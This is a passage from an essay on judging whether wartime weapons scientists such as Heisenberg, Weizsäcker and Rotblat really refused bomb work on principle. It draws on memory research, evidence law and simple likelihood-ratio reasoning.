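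Walker explains the visit differently. In *Copenhagen* (2024), a chapter of his book on the German project, he concludes that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker feared that American atomic bombs would fall on Germany. Heisenberg behaved in much the same way on his other lecture trips abroad. In 1942 he tried to win officials' support by describing the power of atomic bombs and warning that the Americans might get them first, which does not fit with an attempt to stop all nuclear weapons. Walker thinks Heisenberg told Bohr about the German work hoping to learn how far the Americans had got.

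Gottstein objects that Heisenberg could hardly have expected to spy on the Allies through Bohr, who was cut off from them, and Bohr did not recall being asked for information. This is evidence against Walker's view of what Heisenberg hoped to learn, but not against the idea that he feared an atomic bomb would be used on Germany. Heisenberg's widow wrote in her memoirs that this thought "constantly tortured" him, and she thought it was probably his strongest reason for going.

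Heisenberg could have feared an American bomb and still proposed that nobody build one. Someone who expects the other side to get the bomb first has good reason to propose that, as he partly admitted to Jungk. So the offer, if he made it, would show that he did not want the Americans to have a bomb Germany could not match, but not what he would have done if Germany had been ahead.

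## Can people honestly misremember their own motives?

In his unsent letter to Heisenberg, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg's memory had deceived him. This is a milder charge than lying, and it may be the right one, but nobody recorded their conversation, so historians can't measure how inaccurate either man's memory had become. John Dean, formerly President Nixon's counsel, described private conversations in detail without knowing that tapes of them existed, so his memory can be checked against the recordings.

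### John Dean and the White House tapes

In June 1973 Dean testified to the Senate committee investigating Watergate, the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices by men working for Nixon's re-election and the White House's attempt to cover it up. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings, although he had kept no diary. He said he had gone through newspaper clippings to remind himself what he had been doing at the time. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Soon after his testimony, the committee learned that Nixon had secretly taped all conversations in the Oval Office.

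*John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) treated Dean's testimony and the transcripts as if they came from a memory experiment. Neisser could compare them for only two of the meetings Dean described, those of 15 September 1972 and 21 March 1973, because only those published transcripts seemed to be unedited.

On 15 September a grand jury indicted seven men, none of them senior, and Dean went to see Nixon expecting praise. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted, and told Dean he had done a good job. Dean said he replied that others had done more difficult things, and warned that the matter might one day start to unravel.

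Almost none of this is in the transcript. Nixon opened with "You had quite a day today, didn't you?" and offered no praise at that point. Dean gave no warning, and told Nixon that by election day "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Later in the meeting Nixon did compliment him on "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean didn't mention this striking phrase to the senators. Neisser thinks Dean was remembering a fantasy of the meeting, in which everyone behaved as he wished they had.

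Neisser doesn't think Dean was lying about Nixon. The real conversation incriminated the president just as badly as the one Dean described, so Dean had nothing to gain by changing it. When Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had said that no one in the White House had been indicted, Dean answered that he couldn't recall, although "yes" would have helped him. Under further questioning he became less careful. He said one of Nixon's supposed compliments was "close to the exact language", and he insisted he had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspects that this hard questioning made Dean more credible overall.

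The argument that Dean had nothing to gain doesn't apply to his account of the warning, which made him look wiser and braver than he had been. Neisser allows that Dean may have misrepresented this part deliberately. His testimony is therefore not a pure case of honest error, and even a transcript doesn't always show which errors were honest.

Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March much better. He spent about an hour alone with Nixon, delivering a report he had prepared, and he later described that hour quite accurately. He correctly recalled saying that there was a cancer growing on the presidency, a phrase he had planned the day before and used more than once. But he also testified that he had told Nixon the cancer would kill him, and he had not said that. Haldeman then joined them, and Dean's testimony barely mentioned the remaining 45 minutes.

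At the meeting on 21 March, Nixon said repeatedly that he could get a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered this but placed it on 13 March, eight days too early. He told the senators he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it. The transcript for 13 March contains no such remark. An error of eight days can matter a great deal in judging whether someone objected to a decision, because it can make an objection raised afterwards seem to have come before.

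Dean was right on the main question. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the most senior White House staff went to prison for what Dean said they had done. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like Dean's of the million dollars, which feel like a single episode but represent something that happened many times. Heisenberg's memory of his proposal to Bohr could be of this kind. If he had often wished during the war that nobody would build a bomb, he might later have remembered that real wish as an explicit proposal to Bohr that he never made.

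Dean's case gives this charitable reading only limited support. He was reliable about Nixon, but he exaggerated his own importance and recalled a warning he never gave. Retrospective claims of restraint are also usually about the speaker's own role. Neisser guesses, too, that Dean, who was ambitious and self-centred, rebuilt his memories more than most people would.

### Remembering an opinion after changing it

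Most people who describe their old motives are trying to recall what they thought, which seems to be especially hard for people who have since changed their minds.

PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes an experiment on how people remember their past opinions, published in 1973 by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman. They asked high school students for their opinions on various social issues, including the busing of children to racially integrate schools. A couple of weeks later, they put students who agreed about busing into small groups. Each group also included a student who was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared arguments for the other side. These arguments were persuasive. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and said that they would check. Students who had favoured busing recalled having opposed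 it, and those who had opposed it recalled being much more favourable than they had been. A comparison group that had not taken part in the discussion recalled its answers accurately.

In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams found much the same with a longer gap. They surveyed students on a nine-point scale, and two months later gave those with views near either end an article that agreed or disagreed with them. According to Grand Valley State University's *Do you remember changing your mind*, students who read an opposing article moved towards the middle of the scale and recalled their original answer as much closer to their new view than it had been.

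In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that when people can't retrieve an old attitude directly, they start from their current one and ask themselves whether it is likely to have changed. They answer using a rough personal theory about which things stay the same. People generally expect their moral and political views to be stable, so they assume they always thought what they think today.

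A German physicist who signed the Göttingen Declaration in 1957 and saw himself as having settled principles would therefore tend to remember opposing the bomb in 1942 whether or not he had, and without any wish to deceive.

Ross's theory also predicts the opposite error, in which people overestimate how much they have changed. In an experiment that Michael Conway and Ross published in 1984, students took a study-skills course that didn't improve their grades. Afterwards, they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Someone who has had a moral awakening may similarly exaggerate how blind they were beforehand, so confessions can be inaccurate too.

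### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

People can also remember correctly what they did but be wrong about why. Evidence for this comes from experiments on "choice blindness", in which researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected, then ask them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarizes the first of these experiments, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces 15 times. Three of those times, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. People failed to object in 87 percent of these cases, and some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

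*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. In a park, 160 people rated 12 statements, such as that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper then came off the form, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. When asked to read their answers aloud and explain them, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. People were more likely to notice when they had rated a statement strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

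More recent work suggests that many people in such experiments notice the switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of their choices. The participants pointed out 56 percent of the swaps at the time. After they were told about the swaps, they could pick out 83 percent of the ones they had let pass, and they seldom picked an unswapped photograph. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, whether or not they spoke up. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought it was part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

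This seriously challenges the original interpretation but probably doesn't refute it. In a second experiment, with faces, Grassi and colleagues found that people could later identify only 29 percent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Hall's team had also asked people afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, which revealed few additional detections.

If Grassi and colleagues are right about most cases, though, many of the participants weren't honestly mistaken about their choice. They were going along with a situation that seemed to call for a reason. On either interpretation, people can readily give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with their choice. Some of the men at Farm Hall may well have gone along with Weizsäcker's reason in a similar way, at the table with colleagues they had to live with.

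### Remembering one's own wrongs

The students in the busing experiment had no obvious reason to prefer one past opinion to another. People who have fallen short of their own standards do have such a reason, and some evidence suggests that it affects what they remember.

Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, ran five experiments with 3,190 people. Participants divided money between themselves and anonymous strangers five times. In most of the experiments, they first said what they thought was a fair share. Later, in a surprise test, they were asked to recall how much they had given on average, and accurate answers earned them more money. Those who had given less than they thought fair tended to remember giving more than they had. Those who had met their own standard showed no such bias, even if their standard was low.

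This probably wasn't just an innocent inference. If people who had forgotten the amount simply guessed that they gave what they normally think is right, those who had given more than they thought fair should have remembered giving less, and they didn't. In the last experiment, the researchers dictated the amounts. People who gave less than they thought fair and still felt partly responsible showed a flattering bias in memory, while people who felt no responsibility did not. Carlson and colleagues concede that these two groups may have differed in other ways. They also can't entirely rule out that some participants knew the truth and paid a little to look better, though the setting was anonymous.

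Saucet and Villeval (2019) found a different pattern in a similar game. Their participants remembered their generous choices more often than their selfish ones, but there was no clear sign that they inflated the amounts. Selective recall alone could make a claim about motives misleading. A scientist who accurately remembers three evenings of doubt but has forgotten the months of enthusiasm will give a false overall account, even though each detail is true.

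A better-known claim in this field has weaker evidence. In 2016 Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported nine studies of "unethical amnesia", their term for memories of one's own misdeeds fading faster than other memories. Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, pointed out that only one of the nine measured whether the memories were accurate. In that study, 88 people read a story about a student tempted to cheat and imagined being that student. A week later, those whose character had cheated got 14.4 of 18 questions about the story right, against 15.2 for the others. Stanley and colleagues tried three times to reproduce this, with about 230 people each time, and found no significant difference; in two of the three attempts, those whose character had cheated scored slightly higher.

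Kouchaki states on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for three of the nine studies and that Kouchaki never had the raw data for them. Harvard Business School investigated Gino over alleged problems in four other papers, and Gino disputes that investigation in *Out of Scope*. The accuracy study was not one of those three studies, so the main reason to doubt it is the failed replications.

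The claim that such memories are less vivid has held up better. *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed* reports that people remembered their real wrongs less vividly than the times they acted rightly, and rated the wrongs as less intentional. But a less vivid memory isn't necessarily less accurate, and Dean's vivid memory of the chair was wrong.

### From small choices to grave ones

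Deciding whether to help a dictator get an atomic bomb is far more serious than deciding how to split a few francs with a stranger. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that they studied minor lapses and that people may remember serious ones well. Stanley and colleagues cite two studies of convicted offenders that support this possibility. In one, half of 105 prisoners had repeated, intrusive and very vivid memories of their crimes. In the other, 50 murderers described their killings more vividly than they described a happy event. Neither study shows that the memories were accurate, but it seems unlikely that someone would simply forget doing something terrible.

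Restraint, however, often leaves no such event to remember. A physicist who says he held back for years has to recall an attitude, so the experiments on changed opinions are a closer comparison than the studies of murderers. Those experiments still differ from the real case. The busing students were teenagers whose views changed in a single discussion, whereas some scientists had thought about the bomb for years, and a conviction strong enough to risk one's life for is presumably harder to misremember. On the other hand, the experimenters waited a couple of months at most, while Heisenberg wrote to Jungk more than fifteen years after he saw Bohr. In that time he could also tell the story and read other people's versions of it. Nobody has run an experiment with stakes and delays like these, so the size of the effect in such cases is unknown.

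Still, the studies give good reason not to trust a witness's manner. Someone who refused on principle and someone who wrongly remembers refusing will both be sincere, so their sincerity doesn't help us tell them apart, and vivid detail doesn't help much more. Repetition may help if the person was already repeating the point at the time, as Dean was with his cancer metaphor, but a story first told after the event can become just as fixed. Weizsäcker's long consistency after August 1945 is therefore weak evidence of what he wanted in 1941.

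None of this shows that Weizsäcker or any other witness was wrong. The experiments found average tendencies, and many participants remembered accurately. In Carlson's third experiment, more than half of the 143 people who gave less than they thought fair recalled the amount without error. The findings apply to accusers as much as to the accused, so they are as much a reason to check Bohr's memory as Heisenberg's.

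## What evidence separates refusal from self-justification?

Sincere witnesses can be wrong about their own motives, and a false story can stay the same for decades, so the way people tell their story reveals little about whether they really refused. It is more useful to look for evidence that would probably be different if they had not. Six tests help to find it:

1. Timing: Did someone record the reason before the speaker had a motive to invent it?
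2. Ability: Could the person have done what they say they declined to do, and did they know it?
3. Conduct: Did the person's actions at the time fit the stated reason?
4. Cost: Did the person give up something that someone without the principle would have kept?
5. Independence: Does the claim have support from a source with no stake in it, or from a record not meant for the public?
6. Rival explanation: Does the evidence fit principle better than it fits ordinary causes, such as a lack of means, money or orders?

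People who really refused can fail several of these tests, and people who didn't can pass some, so judging a claim requires knowing why each test works and when it doesn't.

### When did the motive begin?

American courts apply a strict version of the timing test. When one side accuses a witness of inventing a story, the other side often replies that the witness told the same story earlier. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that earlier statements can rebut such an accusation only if the witness made them before the alleged motive to lie arose.

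In that case the prosecution accused a father of abusing his young daughter. The defence argued that the girl had invented the story so she could stay with her mother. Six witnesses told the jury what the girl had said to them, but she had said all of it while living with her mother, when she already had the alleged motive.

Once people have a motive to tell a story, we would expect them to tell it whether or not it is true, so repeating it doesn't make it more credible. Weizsäcker's consistency after the night of Hiroshima is therefore weak evidence, even though he kept to his account for almost fifty years. Houtermans's message that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work is much stronger evidence because it dates from the war.

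But *Tome* is about what a jury may hear, and a statement that fails the timing test can still be true. Doctors in that case had testified to physical signs of abuse. A physicist who first spoke of his scruples in 1945 may have had them since 1939, though a statement made that late doesn't support his claim.

It can also be hard to say when a motive began, as the majority in *Tome* conceded, and lawyers dispute the timing. The Justice Department's brief in *Prieto v. United States* describes a trial in which the defence argued that a witness already had a motive to lie before he made his earlier statement.

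During the war, the German physicists needed to look useful, but from the summer of 1945 they could gain credit with the Allies by having been reluctant. Any reluctance they showed during the war is therefore stronger evidence than it looks, and their wartime enthusiasm is weaker. The date on a diary entry can also mislead, as in the Farm Hall diary, which Bagge published in 1957 with altered entries.

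Unlike consistent statements, contradictions are informative at any date, because someone polishing a story doesn't usually want two versions of it. The evidence rule that the Supreme Court (2026) adopted, effective that December, makes a similar distinction. Under it, a consistent earlier statement must answer some attack on the witness, but an inconsistent one need not, as long as the witness is in court to be questioned about it. Heisenberg's conflicting recollections at Farm Hall are a reason to be careful with his memory, but they are not evidence of his motives.

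### Witnesses in spite of themselves

The French medievalist Marc Bloch, in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, which he was writing in 1942, divided historical evidence into voluntary and involuntary testimony. Herodotus gave voluntary testimony, since he wrote so that people would remember great deeds. The Egyptians who put guides to the afterlife in tombs gave involuntary testimony, since they meant the guides only for the dead and the gods. Bloch thought historians had rightly come to rely more and more on involuntary testimony, and he called the people who left it "witnesses in spite of themselves". He thought anyone would swap all the newspapers of 1938 or 1939 for a few secret diplomatic papers or confidential reports by military chiefs.

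Bloch knew that such papers could be dishonest, since forgers produced false papal bulls and ambassadors and merchants lied in their letters. But he argued that they did not design their lies for later historians. Weizsäcker may well have exaggerated when he told the Army about a new explosive, but he was not trying to influence a debate about German guilt.

*Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* describes the historian Arthur Marwick's distinction between witting testimony, which is what a writer meant to convey, and unwitting testimony, which is what later readers can learn from the document without the writer having intended it. The same document can contain both. In the Army's report of February 1942, the praise of plutonium is witting testimony, and the lack of any technical work on it is unwitting.

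When no disinterested source exists, it helps to ask whether a statement serves or harms the speaker's interests. US courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning second-hand reports of what someone said outside court. The U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* make an exception when the speaker can no longer testify and the statement was so damaging to their own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Older common law covered only damage to money or property. The federal rule adds legal liability, and a broader version in Open Casebook's *803(24): Statements Against Interest* also covers the risk of "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace".

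For most scientists, the relevant damage is disgrace, and what is disgraceful depends on who is listening. Bagge's admission at Farm Hall that not all of the German scientists there had been unwilling would have embarrassed him in front of an Allied officer, but much less in front of Diebner, who had run the project for the Army. Weizsäcker's "on principle" was not purely self-serving in August 1945, since it would have sounded like a confession of sabotage to the Germans whom Gerlach feared. This gives his statement a little more weight than his critics usually allow, though he was a British prisoner and may have been thinking more about the British.

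An honest admission doesn't make the claims around it more credible. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered the confession of Reginald Harris, whom police had caught driving a car with 19 kilograms of cocaine in it. Harris admitted carrying the drugs but said they belonged to someone else. The Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, because "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg went further in a separate opinion, reasoning that even Harris's admissions did little to incriminate him further because police had caught him with the drugs.

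Heisenberg told Ermenc in 1967 that the physicists had not wanted the bomb but had also been thinking of their own safety. The admission about safety supports only the claim that they were afraid, though its candor can make the whole answer seem trustworthy.

*Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, a later amendment with a drafters' note, directs judges in criminal cases to weigh a confession's timing and spontaneity, the speaker's likely motives, and any outside evidence for or against it. Wirtz's "I'm glad we didn't have it" does well on spontaneity, but his relief doesn't mean he had refused.

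The independence test can mislead when several apparently separate sources all depend on one. Ladenburg's letter involved three men, but it is only as reliable as what Houtermans knew.

Private papers also reach historians unevenly. Bloch pointed out that revolutions expose ministers' secret notes before they can burn them, and that archives hold the records of bankrupt firms that would have pulped them if they had prospered. The 1941 patent draft is available because Germany lost the war and its papers ended up in Russia. Institutions that survive can keep their drafts private, so they may look more principled than those whose papers became public.

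### What was there to refuse?

The ability test covers both what researchers could do, which determines the effect of their restraint, and what they believed they could do, which bears on their motives. Suppose a physicist wrongly thinks he is a year away from a bomb and burns his notes. He has prevented nothing, but he deserves credit for refusing. If he instead wrongly thinks a bomb is impossible, he never has to decide whether to build one.

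In practice, the German physicists could not have refused to build a bomb, because Germany lacked the industry and they had not done the design work. But they could have refused in smaller ways, by keeping quiet about plutonium, leaving explosives out of their talks to officials, or being less eager for a reactor. These choices were theirs to make, so they are better evidence of whether the physicists acted on principle than anyone's opinion about what would have happened if Germany had been richer.

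The test is unfair to people who avoided learning how to do something because they did not want to do it. A critic can later say they were too ignorant to refuse. Heisenberg is not a convincing example of this, since he neglected the reactor as well.

### Actions and their price

Conduct is useful evidence because doing something usually takes more effort than saying it. The most informative actions are those people chose themselves. An Army physicist who writes a report on orders shows little about his wishes. Weizsäcker's offer of a new explosive in July 1940 and his patent draft look much more like his own initiative.

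Even so, people's actions can contradict their words in ways that later readers find hard to believe. Bloch describes a document in which the emperor Otto I granted the popes territory, though nobody could put the grants into effect. They contradicted what Otto had done before and did not change what he did afterwards. The document is genuine, although common sense suggests a forgery. Bloch concluded that what people wrote and what they did differed more in that period than we would expect.

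A dictatorship can widen that gap too. Houtermans wrote a paper on making plutonium in the same year that he risked his life to warn the Americans, so anyone who had only the paper would have misjudged him.

A sacrifice is good evidence of principle when people without the principle would rarely have made it, and his warning also meets that test. By contrast, nothing in the wartime papers suggests that Heisenberg or Weizsäcker gave up a post, a grant or a promotion to avoid weapons work. Weizsäcker benefited from working on the uranium project, because it gave his colleagues an argument for getting his call-up order reversed.

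The relevant sacrifice is the one people expected to make when they acted. Someone who expected praise but was fired has not shown a willingness to suffer. People also make large sacrifices for reasons unrelated to conscience, such as pride, a feud with a superior or the prospect of a better job.

### Ordinary causes

Most weapons that were never built went unbuilt for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of funding. Under the rival-explanation test, we ask how surprising each piece of evidence would be if ordinary reasons were the full explanation. The absence of a German bomb would not be surprising at all, since the Army had declined to fund one, so it is no evidence of refusal. Heisenberg's silence about explosives in his May 1943 lecture is more surprising, though fear would also explain it.

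An ordinary cause can be enough to explain an outcome without being the only cause. A vegetarian in a town with no butcher is still a vegetarian, but the lack of meat in the kitchen is no longer evidence of it. The physicists may likewise have been unwilling as well as unable, but we need other evidence to tell whether they were unwilling.

A critic can also find a selfish motive for almost any decision, but a selfish motive needs as much evidence as a noble one. The historian Marc Bloch knew a veterinarian in the First World War who refused on principle to believe the newspapers but believed any absurd rumour he heard from a chance companion. Readers make the same mistake when they dismiss everything Heisenberg said after 1945 but trust every hostile anecdote about him.

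### Putting the evidence together

There is a simple formula for combining evidence of different strengths:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before we look at a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. To turn odds into a probability, we divide the odds by one plus the odds, so odds of 1:4, or 0.25, become 0.25 / 1.25 = 20 percent.

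A hypothetical weapons scientist says in old age that he refused on principle to work on a bomb. All the numbers here are invented. We start with odds of 1:4 that he refused, then consider an interview he gave thirty years later, a letter a third party wrote at the time, and a patent application for a bomb filed in his name.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of refusal |
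|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Late interview | 1.1 | 0.275 | about 22% |
| Third party's letter from the time | 5 | 1.375 | about 58% |
| Bomb patent | 0.2 | 0.275 | about 22% |

The interview is very weak evidence that he refused, because almost anyone in his position would say the same. If 88 out of 100 scientists who had refused would say so in old age, and 80 out of 100 who had not refused would also claim they had, the likelihood ratio is 88/80, or 1.1. If he made no such claim, that would be more informative, because the ratio would be 12/20, or 0.6, and the probability that he refused would fall from 20 to about 13 percent.

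Perhaps 10 in 100 refusers would have such a letter in their favour, against 2 in 100 of the others. Although rare in both groups, the letter is strong evidence because it is five times as common among refusers. For the patent, the figures might be 4 in 100 refusers and 20 in 100 of the others. The letter and the patent then cancel out exactly, and our estimate returns to what it was after the interview.

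This arithmetic works only if each ratio accounts for the evidence already counted. Suppose the scientist gives thirty interviews. Multiplying the odds by 1.1 thirty times would raise the probability from 20 to about 81 percent, which is absurd, because once he has told the story in one interview we expect to hear it in the rest. Similarly, a second letter that merely repeats the first should have a ratio of about 1. Using 5 again would wrongly raise the probability from 58 to about 87 percent.

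Multiplication also fails when people change their minds. Suppose the patent dates from 1941 and the letter describes the scientist's reluctance in 1943. The two documents cancel out only if we assume he was willing throughout or unwilling throughout. With the same invented figures, the chance of finding both is 0.4 percent if he was always unwilling (10 percent × 4 percent) and also 0.4 percent if he was always willing (2 percent × 20 percent). But if he was willing in 1941 and unwilling by 1943, the chance is 2 percent (10 percent × 20 percent), five times higher. Any claim of refusal therefore needs a date.

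Nobody can measure these ratios for real physicists, and the result depends heavily on the prior odds. The formula still helps show where people disagree. Powers would presumably give Houtermans's message a high ratio, while Walker, who thinks the institute's papers show that Heisenberg delayed nothing, would give it one much closer to 1. They could then argue about how Houtermans knew what Heisenberg wanted, which is a better question than whether Heisenberg was a good man.

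### Heisenberg and Weizsäcker

The tests give different results on whether the two physicists people most often discuss together held back from a bomb on principle during the war.

| Test | Heisenberg | Weizsäcker |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Partial pass. Houtermans reported his reluctance in April 1941, but his own moral statements begin in August 1945. | Fail. His own moral explanation first appears on the night of Hiroshima. |
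| Ability | Mostly fail. He could not have built a bomb and had not worked out how much material it needed. He could have told officials less. | Mostly fail. He could not have built a bomb either. But in 1940 he could have kept the idea of a reactor-made explosive to himself, and he offered it to the Army. |
| Conduct | Mixed. He pressed for a reactor in 1941 and described explosives to officials in 1942, but left them out of his lecture in May 1943. | Fail for 1940 and 1941, when he promoted a new explosive and drafted a patent claim on a plutonium bomb. Unclear afterwards. |
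| Cost | Fail. He gave up nothing that we know of. | Fail. He gave up nothing that we know of. |
| Independence | Weak pass. Houtermans had little reason to flatter him, but the message is hearsay. | Mostly fail. His own papers point the other way, though Bagge allowed that he might not have wanted success. |
| Rival explanation | Fail. Disbelief in a quick bomb, fear and boredom explain most of what he did. | Fail. His later quiet could be a change of heart, but the Army's loss of interest explains it about as well. |

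Heisenberg and Weizsäcker differ most on timing, conduct and independence. Heisenberg has one piece of wartime evidence in his favour, and the documents that count most against him are talks in which he was trying to win support for the project. Weizsäcker has no comparable evidence, and he went well beyond what was needed to keep the project alive.

Weizsäcker made a bigger claim of restraint at Farm Hall than Heisenberg did. Heisenberg's claim that the physicists had not been entirely keen on building a bomb is plausible, though unproven. Much less evidence supports his later suggestion that he had steered the minister away from one. Weizsäcker's claim is false about himself in 1940 and 1941. It may be true of him later in the war, but there is little evidence for that beyond his word.

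Both men do much better when the tests are applied to the Göttingen Declaration of 1957, so even they could pass, although refusal was much safer by then.

### Are the tests fair to people who really refused?

People who opposed the bomb in wartime Germany had excellent reasons not to write it down, so a lack of documents is only weak evidence that they had no objections. If only 5 in 100 secret objectors would have left a record that survives, and nobody else would have left one, finding nothing has a ratio of 0.95 in the formula and lowers the probability that someone objected from 20 percent to about 19 percent. In a free country where 80 in 100 objectors would have left some trace, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

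This is a good defence of people for whom we have no papers, but Weizsäcker left plenty. His defenders could answer that enthusiasm under a dictatorship is unreliable too. That is fair up to a point, and it should move the likelihood ratio for his patent draft closer to 1. But he probably didn't need to claim a plutonium bomb to stay out of trouble, since the institute's own application left bombs out and there is no sign that anyone suffered for it.

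Another objection is that the tests force a choice between principle and self-interest, although most people act from both. Heisenberg probably disliked the idea of Hitler with a bomb, and probably also feared promising one and failing. We can allow for mixed motives by asking whether he would have acted differently without his principles, rather than whether principle was his reason. The answer seems to be no for most of what he did between 1939 and 1942, but it might be yes for his reticence in 1943. The evidence can therefore support the modest claim that he had some scruples and that they may have made him quieter.

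If we believe only researchers who sacrificed something to refuse, we will mostly believe those who were secure enough to do so. A famous professor can quarrel with a ministry and keep his house, but a young assistant who leaves a protected project may be at the front within weeks, and his family may depend on his salary.

A sacrifice should count for much more as evidence of a real objection than its absence counts against one. Suppose that 10 in 100 people with a real objection would give up their post over it, and that 1 in 100 people without one would leave anyway. Leaving is then 10 times as likely for someone with a real objection, so it raises a 20 percent probability that the objection was real to about 71 percent. Staying is 90/99 as likely, so it lowers that probability only to about 19 percent. Staying should count more heavily against people who had more room to refuse. Heisenberg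 was a Nobel laureate whom ministers came to hear, so the lack of any sacrifice counts rather more against him than against the young men who worked under him.

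## How have other weapons scientists' claims held up?

Unlike Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, some weapons scientists left, lost their posts or objected while the work was going on. Historians can now check the stories told about them against letters, police files and secret reports.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the American bomb project in December 1944, seven months before the first test. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

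Rotblat published his reasons for leaving Los Alamos in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from that article, he wrote that he had worked on the bomb to prevent a Nazi victory. Over dinner in March 1944, General Groves remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Bohr also talked to Rotblat about the danger of an arms race. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

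This explanation fails the timing test. Rotblat published it forty years after he left, having spent most of those years campaigning against nuclear weapons. At first he had a reason to keep quiet, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. He and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. After the war he didn't like to talk about it. He told Sherwin that he wrote the article only because the *Bulletin*'s editors pressed him, and one of them made it a condition of doing him a favour. Someone trying to build a reputation on the story would probably have told it sooner.

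The cover story makes the evidence unusually hard to use. A letter from 1944 would normally be stronger evidence than an article from 1985, but if Rotblat was telling the truth, such a letter might well give the false reason. He also lost many of his papers from the time when a box of his research notes and correspondence disappeared from the train between Washington and New York.

Other papers did survive. Martin Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, reported that documents in the archive are inconsistent with some aspects of Rotblat's account, and considered how the contradictions could have arisen. Some contradictions were almost inevitable, because Rotblat was writing after forty years. John Dean dated a conversation eight days too early after only three months. A wrong date for a dinner would not be evidence about Rotblat's motive, but a document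 showing that he had asked to go home before he heard the news about Germany would be much more damaging to his account.

Rotblat's accounts differ on a point that bears on his motive. In 1985 he said Groves had called defeating the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, though he admitted he wasn't sure of the exact words. In 1989 he told Sherwin that Groves had called it one purpose of the project, which is less shocking. Groves certainly held a similar view. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had come to see Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the project on that basis.

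Sherwin also questioned Rotblat's dates. Rotblat said Chadwick had told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, according to intelligence. Sherwin believed that nobody really knew this until Goudsmit's mission found the evidence later that year, but Rotblat stood by October. Rotblat may well have been right, since Peierls had been reading the German journals for the British and had found the results reassuring.

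Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown makes a more serious challenge, arguing that the authorities pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had turned down British citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland after the war, and Groves had made an exception to let him into the project. By late 1944 the Red Army held eastern Poland, so it would be understandable if Groves no longer wanted him at Los Alamos. Security agents had followed him for months and reported that he planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

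Rotblat said that he learned about this dossier only after he had asked to leave, and that he refuted it by showing he could not have been where the agents said he was. The evidence for this order of events is largely his own word, but if he was right, the dossier was an obstacle to his leaving rather than the cause.

Joseph Rotblat's cover story was partly true, because he was worried about his wife, who did not survive the Holocaust. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled discussing personal matters with a woman outside the project and said he suspected someone had overheard and distorted their conversations.

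Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, yet they stayed when the fear had gone. Rotblat thought the most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. Since the end of the German threat was not enough to make most people leave, his departure looks more like an act of conscience. But he was also the only Polish citizen in the British team, and his wife was missing in Poland. These circumstances explain why he left when most stayed about as well as his scruples do.

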